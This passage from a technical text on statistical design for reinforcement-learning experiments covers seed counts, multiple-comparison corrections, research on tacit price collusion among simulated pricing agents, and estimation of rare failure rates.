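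$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the true share of training runs with a given outcome is 5%, the 95% margin of error on the estimated share is 4.3 percentage points with 100 runs and 1.3 points with 1,024. The main sample of *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) has 1,024 trained pairs of pricing agents.

Comparing two shares is more demanding still. A yes-or-no outcome has variance $p(1-p)$, so the power formula becomes

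$$n = \frac{(z_{\text{sig}} + z_{\text{power}})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Suppose a safeguard halves the share of runs that end in collusion. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% takes about 430 runs per arm, and detecting a fall from 5% to 2.5% takes about 900. A thousand runs per setting may sound extravagant, but it is about what this question requires. (A failure that one trained policy commits only in rare episodes is a separate estimation problem.)

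### Why five seeds can look like enough

A fast simulator also lets researchers check how many seeds are worth running. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) did this in *CRAX* for single robots that must earn rewards while keeping unsafe behavior within a limit, for instance by crossing an arena while avoiding hazards. They trained eight algorithms on the easiest level of eight tasks, with 20 seeds for each combination, for a total of 1,280 runs of 500 million steps each. They then calculated how the 95% interval around the average final score narrowed as they added seeds.

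With two seeds, the interval was about plus or minus 90% of the average. It narrowed to 40% with three seeds and 22% with five. Because each extra seed takes as much compute as the first, Tomilin and colleagues see little benefit in running more than five on most tasks, though they used ten for their main results.

Much of this pattern would appear with almost any data. The usual 95% confidence interval for the mean of a small sample extends 9.0 sample standard deviations each way with two runs, 2.5 with three, 1.2 with five and 0.5 with twenty. It narrows sharply at first mostly because two or three runs give a poor estimate of the spread between runs. It narrows slowly after that because halving the interval takes about four times as many runs.

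Stopping at five or ten runs can be sensible for estimating an average, but it can miss rare failures. Suppose 95% of runs on a task score about 100, with a standard deviation of 5, and the other 5% score zero. The true average is 95. Five runs will usually all come from the successful group and give an interval of roughly 94 to 106. That interval contains the true average, but nothing in the data shows that one run in twenty fails completely.

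Similarly, Tomilin and colleagues found that the interval on two tasks was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to agree and later ones did not. On the hardest tasks, the interval was still about 30% of the average at 20 seeds, which they attribute to occasional runs that failed to learn a useful policy. Such failures may be the main result of a safety experiment, even though they are a nuisance for ranking algorithms.

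### What more seeds do not fix

All the runs in a batch share the same reward, environment and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate that the researcher chooses before training). Running a thousand seeds can show precisely how often a behaviour emerges under those choices, but not whether a slightly different choice would change how often it emerges.

The choice of a single hyperparameter can have a large effect. Tomilin and colleagues lowered $\epsilon$, which limits each PPO update, from 0.3 to 0.1. On a block-pushing task, the scores of three algorithms rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, overtaking an algorithm that had scored higher. Running more seeds at 0.3 would only have made the original ranking look more certain.

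The remedy is to spend some of the runs on different settings. If a researcher picks $m$ settings at random from a plausible range and trains $k$ seeds in each, the variance of the estimated average share is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{w}{mk}$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true share between settings and $w$ is the average variance between seeds within a setting. Suppose the share averages 5% and varies between settings with a standard deviation of 10 points. A thousand seeds in one setting then give a standard error of 10 points for the average across settings, almost all of it from the choice of setting. Ten seeds in each of 100 settings cost the same and give a standard error of 1.2 points.

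*Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026) uses this kind of design. It varies two learning rates over a 15-by-15 grid, with at least ten seeds at each point, and maps the fraction of runs in which a moving spatial pattern emerged. Ten seeds are too few to measure the share at any one point, since a count of zero is compatible with a true share of 28%, but the map can show broad regions where the behaviour is common. A program that batches whole runs can give each run a different learning rate or reward weight, because these are just numbers, but a different network size needs a separate batch.

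Extra runs don't correct a faulty measurement. If a test for collusion wrongly flags 2% of honest runs, a true collusion rate of 5% will appear as about 6.9%. With 1,024 runs, the 95% interval would be roughly 5.4% to 8.6%, which excludes the true rate of 5%.

### Large sweeps and false discoveries

Trying more settings also produces more false positives. At the usual 5% significance threshold, 20 tests of changes that have no effect produce one false positive on average, and 225 produce about eleven.

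Krishnamachari describes two standard corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected proportion of false positives among the reported findings. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times $0.05/m$, and counts that result and all those before it as findings.

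Small experiments often have too few runs for such corrections. With five runs per arm, the smallest possible p-value is 0.008, which can't pass Bonferroni's threshold for seven or more comparisons, however large the effect. By the power formula, correcting for 225 comparisons takes about 2.6 times as many runs per arm as a single comparison, which is manageable with a fast simulator.

Searching for the worst case has a similar effect even without a formal test. Suppose a behaviour appears in 5% of runs at every point on a 225-point grid, and a researcher trains ten seeds at each point. There is a 93% chance that at least one point will show the behaviour in three or more runs. A paper that reported only that point would give a failure rate of at least 30% for those settings, although the true rate there is 5%, the same as at every other point.

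Tuning produces the same bias. Patterson and colleagues ran four algorithms 250 times at every combination of settings on six tasks, which by their timings took about 55,000 hours of processor time. They treated the full results as the truth and drew small samples from them to simulate 10,000 papers in which researchers picked the best settings for each task and then ranked the algorithms. With three runs per setting, the ranking was wrong in 47% of the simulated papers on one task and 54% on another. With 30 runs, those rates fell to 22% and 14%. Their alternative uses a few runs to choose one setting for all the tasks, then many more runs to evaluate it. It recovered the correct overall ranking every time, though rankings on individual tasks remained less reliable.

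### Preregistration and held-out seeds

Corrections for multiple comparisons account only for the tests that a researcher reports. Someone who tries several definitions of collusion and keeps the one that gives a clear result has made more comparisons than the paper shows. Preregistration addresses this by fixing the hypothesis, measure and decision rule before the runs begin. As a second safeguard, the researcher can explore with one set of seeds, then test the finding on held-out seeds.

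*Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), a study of models that predict how small drones move, shows why an experiment needs an audit of its design as well as new seeds. An exploratory stage with ten seeds produced a large apparent effect, but an audit found that the two arms were not comparable. The researchers redesigned the experiment, set the main measure and decision rule before running seeds 100 to 119, and excluded the exploratory results from their conclusions. The new seeds protected the final test from choices made after seeing the old data, but without the audit, they would have reproduced the design flaw.

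Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, preregistered a multi-agent experiment. They planned 40 runs, with eight market designs in each of five blocks, and all the runs in a block started from identical parameters. Before the first of these runs, they fixed the hypotheses and froze a copy of the code. They also set the allowed chance of a false positive in advance, at 3% for the main hypothesis and 1% for a secondary one. The paper labels each finding as registered, exploratory or post hoc (chosen after seeing the data). With so few runs, however, the secondary test had only about an even chance of detecting the effect it was designed for, and its result was inconclusive.

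A plan can also fail to anticipate what the agents will do. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) predicted that agents trained with a fixed amount of random exploration would keep a low-cost solution. None of the five runs did, and three fell outside the three preregistered categories. An exploratory batch can reveal the categories before the confirmatory runs begin, and fast runs leave time for both. Using 200 of 1,024 runs to explore and the other 824 for the count would raise the margin of error on a 5% share only from 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points.

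## Testing whether pricing agents learn to collude

Since 2020, researchers have trained many simulated sellers, and most of the resulting pairs charge well above the competitive price without communicating or agreeing to do so. Many researchers call this tacit collusion. They disagree about what the agents have learned, because the high prices could come from a threat to punish price cuts or from a failure to learn that price cuts are profitable.

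### The pricing game

Most of this work builds on a game from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two sellers offer similar but not identical products. In each period, both choose a price at the same time, and the demand for seller $i$'s product is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a_i-p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_j e^{(a_j-p_j)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

This is called logit demand, and it gives the share $q_i$ of customers who buy from seller $i$ at price $p_i$. The others buy from the rival or buy nothing. Here $a_i$ is the product's quality, $a_0$ is the appeal of buying nothing, and $\mu$ measures how much customers' tastes differ. In the standard version, both products have quality 2 and cost 1 to make, $a_0$ is 0, and $\mu$ is 0.25. A seller's reward is its profit, $(p_i - 1)\,q_i$.

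Two prices serve as reference points. At the competitive price, 1.473, neither seller can gain by changing its own price alone in a single period. The monopoly price, 1.925, gives the two sellers the highest combined profit. The demand formula yields these profits per period:

| Seller A's price | Seller B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
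| 1.66 | 1.925 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

If both sellers charge the monopoly price of 1.925, A can gain about 0.07 in profit for one period by cutting its price to 1.66. But if B responds by charging the competitive price for one period, and A does the same before both return to 1.925, A loses about 0.11 in that period. This is more than it gained, so a seller that foresees the response has no reason to undercut.

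Calvano and colleagues gave each seller its own Q-learning table. A seller chooses among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97, based only on the two prices from the previous period, so each table has 225 states and 3,375 entries. The agents choose prices at random at first, and the chance of a random choice decays exponentially. Training ends when neither agent's preferred price has changed in any state for 100,000 periods. With mid-range settings, training took about 850,000 periods.

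The collusion index places the outcome on a scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly):

$$\text{index} = \frac{\bar{x} - x^N}{x^M - x^N}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average outcome after training, $x^N$ is its competitive value and $x^M$ is its monopoly value. Calvano and colleagues compute the index from profits. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso) repeats the experiment with 1,024 pairs and computes the index from prices. The two indices differ because profits rise quickly as prices first move above the competitive level, then flatten out near the monopoly price. If both sellers charge a price halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, the price index is 0.5 but the profit index is 0.71.

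Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate, Calvano and colleagues found average profit indices between 0.70 and 0.90. For the combination they studied most closely, the average was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found nearly the same price level with two sellers. They report an average price index of 0.668, and two sellers who steadily charged the corresponding price would have a profit index of about 0.86.

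Neither result appears to have depended on a fast simulator. Calvano and colleagues define an experiment as 1,000 training runs per setting, so their grid of 10,000 settings implies ten million runs. That work came years before researchers commonly trained agents entirely on a GPU. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained their pairs in eight batches of 128 and name no hardware. Their main sample took about 2 billion steps. At 100,000 steps per second, a modest speed for a compiled program this simple, one processor core would finish in under six hours. Pricing researchers could run large samples early because the environment is a single formula and the agent is a small table. Neural networks need more computation per run, so an accelerator is more useful for them.

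### What happens when one seller cheats

Calvano and colleagues use the economist Joseph Harrington's definition of collusion, which requires both high prices and a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes it worthwhile for firms to keep prices high. Without such a scheme, the agents may have failed to find a more profitable price. In an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, sellers kept output low, and so prices high, even when they had no memory and couldn't have punished anyone.

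If punishment sustains high prices, profits should fall when agents have no memory or care little about the future. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, so that the agents cared much less about later profits, the profit index fell to 0.16. The coarse price grid alone could account for 0.12 of that. Agents without memory also earned little more than competitive profits. High prices in this game therefore seem to depend on both memory and concern for the future.

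A forced-deviation test gives more direct evidence. After training, the researchers make one agent undercut its rival for a single period, choosing the price that earns the most in that period. Both agents then return to their learned policies. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, the rival responded by cutting its own price, and both prices usually climbed back within five to seven periods. More than 95% of the undercuts were unprofitable once later losses were included, and a typical one reduced the deviating agent's discounted profit by 3 to 4%.

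Calvano and colleagues use small price cuts to distinguish punishment from a system settling back after a disturbance, since either could produce a drop followed by a recovery. After a small forced cut, both sellers lowered their prices further in the next period before raising them. Punishment would produce this overshoot, but a system drifting back to its resting point would have no obvious reason to move away from it first. Calvano and colleagues also found that settings with harsher responses had higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76.

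### A market in which punishment should fail

Pricing agents can punish a rival for undercutting only if there are later periods in which to do it. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2024) studies a market with a fixed end. Two airlines sell seats on the same route over 20 periods, after which the planes leave and unsold seats are worth nothing. Each airline has enough seats to sell 440 per period on average, slightly fewer than it would sell at the usual competitive price. This scarcity weakens the incentive to undercut, because an airline gains little from attracting customers it can't seat, so the competitive price rises to 1.693 while the monopoly price stays at 1.925. The study's index is based on profits and starts from the higher competitive level.

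Standard game theory predicts, by backward induction, that collusion will fail. Period 20 is the last, so neither seller can be punished afterwards and both should compete whatever happened before. Both can foresee this in period 19, so colluding then earns no reward in period 20, and they should compete in period 19 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period. The threat of punishment on the next flight could sustain collusion, but the agents observe only current inventories and the latest prices, and don't remember what a rival did on an earlier flight.

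Friedrich and colleagues nevertheless found prices above the competitive level. They trained 100 pairs of agents with PPO and 100 with DQN, the neural-network form of Q-learning. Over the last tenth of training, the average index was 0.43 for PPO and 0.23 for DQN. With both algorithms, prices first fell to the competitive level, then rose as the agents explored less and became more predictable to each other. After training, the DQN agents gradually raised their prices over a flight, and both undercut near the end.

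The agents had apparently learned the last steps of the backward argument without the rest. An agent gains from competing in period 19 only once its rival competes in period 20 regardless of what came before, and the same holds for each earlier period. Learning the whole argument would require a long chain of such adjustments, and exploration fades as the agents learn. Friedrich and colleagues think agents are unlikely to discover the full chain through mostly random exploration. Longer selling periods also led to more collusion, which fits this explanation but would equally fit their view that a longer horizon leaves more time to punish.

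The evidence for punishment is weaker here than in the original game. When the researchers forced one DQN agent to undercut, its rival reacted only slightly. The rival lost about 0.2% of its profit over the whole flight and the cheater broke even, so the reaction was not much of a deterrent. Friedrich and colleagues still conclude that the agents rely on rewards and punishments, because the learned policies, averaged over 100 pairs, set a lower price than before when a rival's price is low. But Calvano and colleagues had warned that policies vary so much between runs that averaging them hides relevant information.

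This study's code is written in JAX and ran on T4 and V100 GPUs, two older data-centre models. A single run takes less than an hour on a laptop, so the 200 main runs would have taken one laptop up to eight days. The GPUs were most useful for the many further comparisons of learning rates, inventories and episode lengths, each with 40 seeds per setting. Collecting each update's data from parallel copies of the market is a common shortcut, but it can itself reduce collusion and so could have distorted the results.

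### The same response to a price rise

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reused the original game and confirmed the forced-deviation result. After an undercut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 of their 1,024 pairs, and 1,006 pairs returned to their earlier behaviour after an average of 4.7 periods. They then tested the same frozen policies to check whether the response works as a punishment.

In one test, they forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level for one period, which helps the rival by sending it extra customers. The rival still cut its price in 960 pairs, typically from about 1.78 to 1.51, and prices then recovered just as they had after an undercut. Epivent and Lambin had already found this response in the same game. This result doesn't rule out punishment, since a strict rule could treat any departure from the usual price as a breach. But it would be strange for a cartel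 to punish a price increase, and the result shows that a price drop after an undercut is not specifically a response to cheating.

The recovery is even less informative. Once learning and random choices are switched off, each of the 225 possible price pairs determines the next, so prices must eventually settle on one pair or a repeating cycle of pairs. Either outcome is called an attractor. In 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs of sellers, all 225 starting points led to the same attractor, so these sellers would return to their usual prices after any disturbance, whatever its cause.

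Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also ran the test on 1,024 untrained pairs of agents, whose tables they had filled with random numbers. These pairs returned to their earlier prices in most trials, but less often than trained pairs (70% compared with 99%) and more slowly (14 steps on average compared with 5).

Calvano and colleagues had already reported in 2020 that 92% of their runs returned to the long-run prices from every possible state. They took this as a sign that the agents had learned to restart cooperation after a disruption, which is useful when both sellers keep experimenting. Their reading remains possible, because a punishment strategy that eventually forgives would also lead every state back to high prices. The attractor count is therefore not evidence against punishment, though it does mean that the recovery in prices can't be used as evidence for it.

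Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran two further tests of whether the agents carry a general rule about cheating. They paired each agent with a scripted seller that charges a high price until the agent undercuts it and then competes forever. Of the 2,048 agents, 1,577 undercut this seller within four periods and never cooperated with it again. The agents had never met such an opponent in training and could no longer learn, so the result mainly shows that what they had learned didn't extend to a new punisher. The researchers also wrote punishment rules by hand and stored them in tables the same size as the agents' own. These rules worked as intended, so the agents' memory was large enough to hold one.

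### Swapping partners

An agent that has learned a strategy for sustaining high prices should be able to use it with other agents trained the same way. Researchers can test this by re-matching, which pairs one seller from each of two training runs. When Calvano and colleagues did this and let the agents keep learning, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. Because the agents were still learning, the recovery reflected new learning as well as what they had learned in their original runs.

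Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, froze the policies instead. They used a grid of 20 prices and trained 250 pairs of agents at each of eight cost levels. With their original partners, the agents reached average profit indices between 0.70 and 0.87. When they were paired with agents from other runs, profits fell to roughly competitive levels and stayed there however long they played. The researchers describe this as overfitting, meaning that a policy works well only with the partner it trained with. Even two pairs that had settled on identical prices could respond very differently to a deviation.

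Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a similar result on the original 15-price grid. Over 2,000 random new pairings, the price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell about as far, to 0.138, when both agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price. The new partners therefore failed because they lacked a shared set of responses that would lead them back to the price both had settled on before, not because they were aiming for different prices.

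Re-matching makes good use of a large population of runs. With $N$ runs, a researcher can combine any run's seller A with any run's seller B, which gives $N^2$ pairings, of which $N$ are the original pairs. Five runs allow 20 new pairings and 1,024 runs allow over a million. The new pairings are cheap because they need no training, but they aren't independent, since each agent appears in many of them. The variance of their average is approximately

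$$\frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{AB}^2}{N^2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ describe how much the result depends on the individual agents and $\sigma_{AB}^2$ describes how much it depends on the particular combination. The first term shrinks only with the number of training runs, so a million pairings give nothing like the precision of a million runs. A large sample has another advantage, which is that it contains enough similar runs to compare. Among five runs, there may be no two that settled on the same price.

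Eschenbaum and colleagues also got high prices to survive a change of partner by restricting each agent's observations to its own last price. At some cost levels, these agents still learned to charge high prices, and the new pairings did about as well as the original ones. But an agent that can't see its rival's price can't respond to an undercut, so a rival could exploit it without penalty. The agents carried a habit of charging high prices over to new partners, and that habit wouldn't count as collusion under Harrington's definition.

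### The most profitable way to cheat

The forced-deviation test covers one kind of cheating, in which a seller cuts its price once and then returns to its usual policy. A more capable cheater could plan several moves ahead and take the rival's response into account. With frozen tables, researchers can calculate the best such plan exactly. Once B's policy is fixed, A faces a single-agent problem with 225 states, and researchers can use dynamic programming to compute the highest discounted profit A can obtain from each state.

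Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the profit from both a one-period undercut and an agent's best plan against its partner. The undercut lost money in 946 of 1,024 pairs, or 92%, much as in the original study. But the best plan increased an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing optimally against their partner, and both agents were doing so in only one pair. They conclude that the rival's response deters simple undercuts but doesn't make high prices the sellers' best choice. On this view, prices stay high because the agents stop exploring before they discover how to cheat profitably.

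This is hard to reconcile with the original paper, which reports that both agents played best responses along the usual price path in about half of the runs, with an average loss of only 0.2% from imperfect play. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the earlier calculation covered only single deviations, after which the agent returned to its learned policy. Repeated deviations could then be profitable even though no single one is. But Calvano and colleagues describe their check as a comparison with the best response to the rival's fixed policy, so differences in training may also matter. In the newer study, every run stopped after 2 million steps and the game restarted from random prices every 10,000 steps, whereas the original runs continued without interruption until the policies were stable.

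To check this, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs under the original stopping rule. The best plan was still profitable, but the average gain fell from 17.5% to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to tell how common profitable cheating is under those conditions. Training a thousand such pairs would take little compute with tables this small, and would show how much of the disagreement comes from training.

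This comparison shows that the same limitation would have affected most of the study's other findings. The right-hand column follows from the results for the full sample.

| Finding from 1,024 pairs | What five pairs could have shown |
|---|---|
| The average price index is 0.668 | An average accurate to about ±0.23, enough to establish that prices are high |
| A one-period undercut loses money in 92% of pairs | A 67% chance that it loses money in all five |
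| 89% of pairs have a single attractor | A 57% chance that all five do |
| Both agents play optimally in one pair | Probably none in five, which is compatible with a true share of up to 43% |
| Re-matching cuts the index from 0.669 to 0.134 | 20 new pairings among the same ten agents |

Five pairs are enough to show that prices are high, and they would probably reveal a collapse as large as the one after re-matching. But they can't distinguish a pattern that always holds from one with exceptions in a tenth of pairs, and claims about mechanism often depend on those exceptions. In 78 pairs, for example, the simple undercut was profitable, yet prices were still stable.

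### Finer price grids

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute their results to the way exploration fades. As the agents make fewer random choices, they keep visiting the same few states, and the table entries for other states keep outdated estimates or their starting values. If this explanation is right, a finer price grid should weaken coordination, because the same amount of exploration has to cover many more states. The researchers tested this by training 1,024 pairs of agents at each of four grid sizes. The average price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200.

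The fall fits their prediction, but agents with more prices to choose from are also less well trained. With 15 prices, 2 million steps update each table entry almost 600 times on average. With 200 prices, the table has 8 million entries, so the same number of steps leaves at least three-quarters of them without an update.

The remaining index of 0.23 may not reflect any coordination. Under the demand formula, the best price against a rival that chooses at random from this range is about 1.58, which gives the same index. Agents on the finest grids may therefore be charging the price that worked best against a rival that was still exploring. This would also explain why the results barely varied between pairs, with a standard deviation below 0.003. Longer training on the fine grids would show whether coordination returns once the agents have enough experience.

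### The case for learned punishment

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) presents the strongest recent case that agents can learn to punish. The study uses soft actor-critic, an algorithm in which one neural network estimates the value of each action and another chooses the action, with an incentive to keep some randomness. The agents can set any price in the range instead of choosing from a grid. What they learn about one price also changes their estimates for similar prices, so they need less experience than agents that store their estimates in a table.

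Frick trained 100 pairs for 50,000 periods, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The average profit index was about 0.30, with individual runs between 0.10 and 0.60. A one-period undercut was unprofitable in 36% of tests (95% interval 30 to 43%). In those cases, the rival cut its price for one period, and then both sellers gradually returned to high prices. This pattern appeared in every run that passed the test and varied less than it had with Q-learning. When undercutting was profitable, the gain was usually only a few hundredths of a percent.

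Some of these figures are weaker evidence of collusion than they appear. By Frick's benchmark, sellers that priced at random would have an index of about 0.40, so an average of 0.30 doesn't establish coordination. Undercutting was unprofitable in 41% of tests after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still near the competitive level and a cut could gain little. The share fell to 29% at 30,000 periods before rising to 36%. An unprofitable undercut is therefore evidence of punishment only if prices are also high. Frick examined the rival's response mainly in runs where undercutting failed, and this selection was likely to include the runs in which the rival had cut its price. Frick acknowledges that it overstates how reliably agents learn to collude.

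In one run, Frick mapped where prices went from every starting point and found two resting points, one at high prices and one near the competitive price. Prices returned to the high level after small deviations, but larger ones left both sellers at the low price. In most of the Q-learning pairs, by contrast, the return to high prices was inevitable. Other runs had either one or two resting points, but Frick doesn't report how many had two. A count across all 100 runs would be a useful next step.

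Frick also tested longer deviations. Of the undercuts that failed when they lasted one period, 83% still failed when the cheater repeated the same price for five. This is a harder test, but it doesn't calculate the cheater's best possible plan. With continuous prices, nobody can list all the states and solve for that plan exactly, but researchers could train a new agent against each frozen policy and measure how much it gains. Frick leaves re-matching to future work, so it isn't known whether these agents' punishments would work on an opponent they hadn't trained with.

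The choice of algorithm seems to matter a great deal. In the same market, Frick found that PPO reached a profit index above 0.80 in around 5,000 periods, but by charging high prices unconditionally, without any punishment. A researcher who chose PPO for its speed on accelerators might therefore be studying a kind of high pricing that tabular methods and soft actor-critic don't produce.

Other work suggests that prices can stay high without the threat of punishment. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) found no credible threats (punishments an agent would gain from carrying out) between trained partners. Yet some of their Q-learning policies kept prices high even against a partner that played the best possible response. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) proves that near-monopoly prices can be an equilibrium even if neither seller's strategy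 contains a threat. One seller uses a learning algorithm that, over time, does at least as well as any fixed price would have done, and the other sets its prices without responding to its rival. The absence of punishment therefore doesn't guarantee that a seller could do better by cutting its price.

Real firms may not be willing to wait for their software to learn to collude. If prices change once an hour, a million periods last more than a century and 50,000 last almost six years. In *Artificial Collusion* (2026), den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel conclude that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objectives. Soft actor-critic shortens the wait, but not enough. Firms could train their software in simulation first, but the re-matching results suggest that coordination learned there would often fail against a competitor's separately trained system.

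### What an authority could detect

A competition authority normally sees prices but not the policies that set them. The simulations give it good reason to worry about high prices, since several research groups have found simulated prices above the competitive level with different algorithms and in different markets. It has much less reason to treat a price war followed by a recovery as proof of a cartel, because among Q-learning agents the same sequence can follow a price rise, and even random tables often produce the recovery.

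Which detection method works depends on which explanation is right. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, assume that colluding Q-learning agents use punishment. They measure how differently an agent sets prices after its rival cooperates versus defects, and reduce the agent's reward during training in proportion to the difference. This greatly reduced collusion in their experiments, but it doesn't confirm the punishment theory, because discouraging agents from reacting to each other would also disrupt a convention specific to two particular partners. The measure would also miss sellers that charge high prices whatever their rival does, such as Frick's PPO agents.

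In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud proposes retraining one seller's algorithm while leaving the others unchanged. If the retrained algorithm learns to exploit its rivals, the test indicates collusion. This should work well on pairs like those of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, most of which leave a profitable deviation undiscovered. But it could miss a cartel whose punishments are fully effective, because the retrained algorithm would find nothing to exploit. An authority with access to the software would do better to run both tests, since each can detect collusion that the other misses.

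The mechanism also affects which remedies would work. Breaking up established pairings, for instance by requiring firms to retrain separately, should disrupt coordination that depends on a particular partner. Arslan, Kim and Xiao's experiment likewise links higher prices to partners that stay together. The disruption may be temporary if the software keeps learning, since the re-matched agents in the original study partly recovered their high profits. Breaking up pairings also wouldn't affect sellers that set high prices regardless of what their rivals do.

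Monitoring prices directly avoids the dispute about mechanism, but an authority then has to know the competitive price. In the airline market of Friedrich and colleagues, limited seating alone raised the competitive price from 1.473 to 1.693. An authority that overlooked the seat limit would calculate a price index of 0.49 for two airlines that were fully competing.

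## Estimating how often rare failures happen

Most pairs of simulated sellers end up charging high prices, so a few training runs are enough to show this behavior. Other failures are much rarer. A trained driving policy might crash once in a million trips, or a training method that usually works might produce a dangerous policy once in a thousand attempts. Fast simulators have made it practical to test a million trips, but thousands of training runs are still practical only for fairly simple agents.

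### Rare episodes and rare training runs

A researcher can measure how often a frozen policy fails by running it through many episodes, each of which counts as one trial. Measuring how often training goes wrong takes more simulation, because each trial requires training new agents from scratch. A StarCraft training run of 2 million steps uses as much simulation as 20,000 test episodes of 100 steps, not counting the time spent on learning.

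Even millions of test episodes can miss a rare bad training run. Suppose one training run in a thousand produces a policy that always fails, and all other policies never fail. If a researcher trains 1,000 policies and tests each one for 3,000 episodes, there is a 37% chance that none of the policies is bad. All 3 million episodes would then succeed, even though the training method's average failure rate is one in a thousand.

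### The rule of three

Suppose a policy fails in a share $p$ of episodes, and a researcher sees no failures in $n$ independent episodes. The probability of that result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting it to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For example, after 300 episodes without a failure, the true rate could still be 1%. If one failure turns up, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$. With no failures, the Wilson interval gives a slightly higher limit than the rule of three, about $3.8/n$, mainly because it is two-sided.

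Bounding a failure rate at one in a million takes 3 million episodes without a failure, or 300 million steps if each episode lasts 100 steps. The test would take about 42 days at the original StarCraft benchmark's 83 steps per second, and about two minutes at the 2.7 million steps per second of JaxMARL's approximation. Both speeds are for agents that act at random, so running a trained network would add time to each. The two games also differ, so a bound obtained in the approximation doesn't carry over to the original.

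The simulated episodes have to be independent. If a policy always picks its most probable action and every episode starts from the same position with the same random numbers, 3 million episodes are the same episode repeated. The starting positions and the other agents' behaviour also need to vary as they would in use.

Measuring a rate takes more episodes than bounding it. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, give the approximate number of episodes needed for a relative error of $\epsilon$:

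$$N \approx \frac{1}{p\,\epsilon^2}$$

Estimating a failure rate of one in a million with a standard error of 10% of that rate takes 100 million episodes. Running them would take about an hour in the JAX version of StarCraft and almost four years in the original.

The rule of three applies to training runs too. To bound the share of runs that produce a bad policy at one in a thousand, an experimenter needs 3,000 runs that produce none. On the simple task where JaxMARL finished 1,024 runs in 198 seconds, 3,000 runs would take about ten minutes. PPO runs on the JAX version of StarCraft averaged ten minutes each, so running 3,000 one after another would take three weeks.

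Training 3,000 large driving policies would be prohibitively expensive. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator developed at Apple that runs 38,400 traffic worlds at once on eight GPUs. One training run takes almost ten days and costs about $8,000, based on the paper's estimate of $5 per million kilometres. Three thousand runs would take 82 years on one such machine and cost about $24 million. Testing would add to this. If a "bad" policy is one that fails more than once in a million episodes, each of the 3,000 policies needs millions of test episodes.

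### Importance sampling

Plain sampling spends nearly all its episodes on uneventful situations. Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the simulator, then corrects the count. Let $X$ stand for everything random about an episode, such as the weather, the starting positions and the other drivers' behaviour. Its probability density is $p_0(X)$ in ordinary traffic and $q(X)$ in the altered simulator. After $N$ episodes drawn from $q$, the estimated failure rate is

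$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p_0(X_i)}{q(X_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[X_i \text{ is a failure}]$$

The last factor is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio in front of it is a weight that shrinks the contribution of situations the simulator now produces too often.

For example, suppose another driver brakes violently in one in 10,000 episodes, and the policy crashes in 1% of those episodes and in no others. The true crash rate is then one in a million. The researcher makes the violent braking happen in half of all episodes, runs 20,000 episodes and sees about 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is $100 \times 0.0002 / 20{,}000$, or one in a million. Plain sampling would need about 100 million episodes to see as many crashes.

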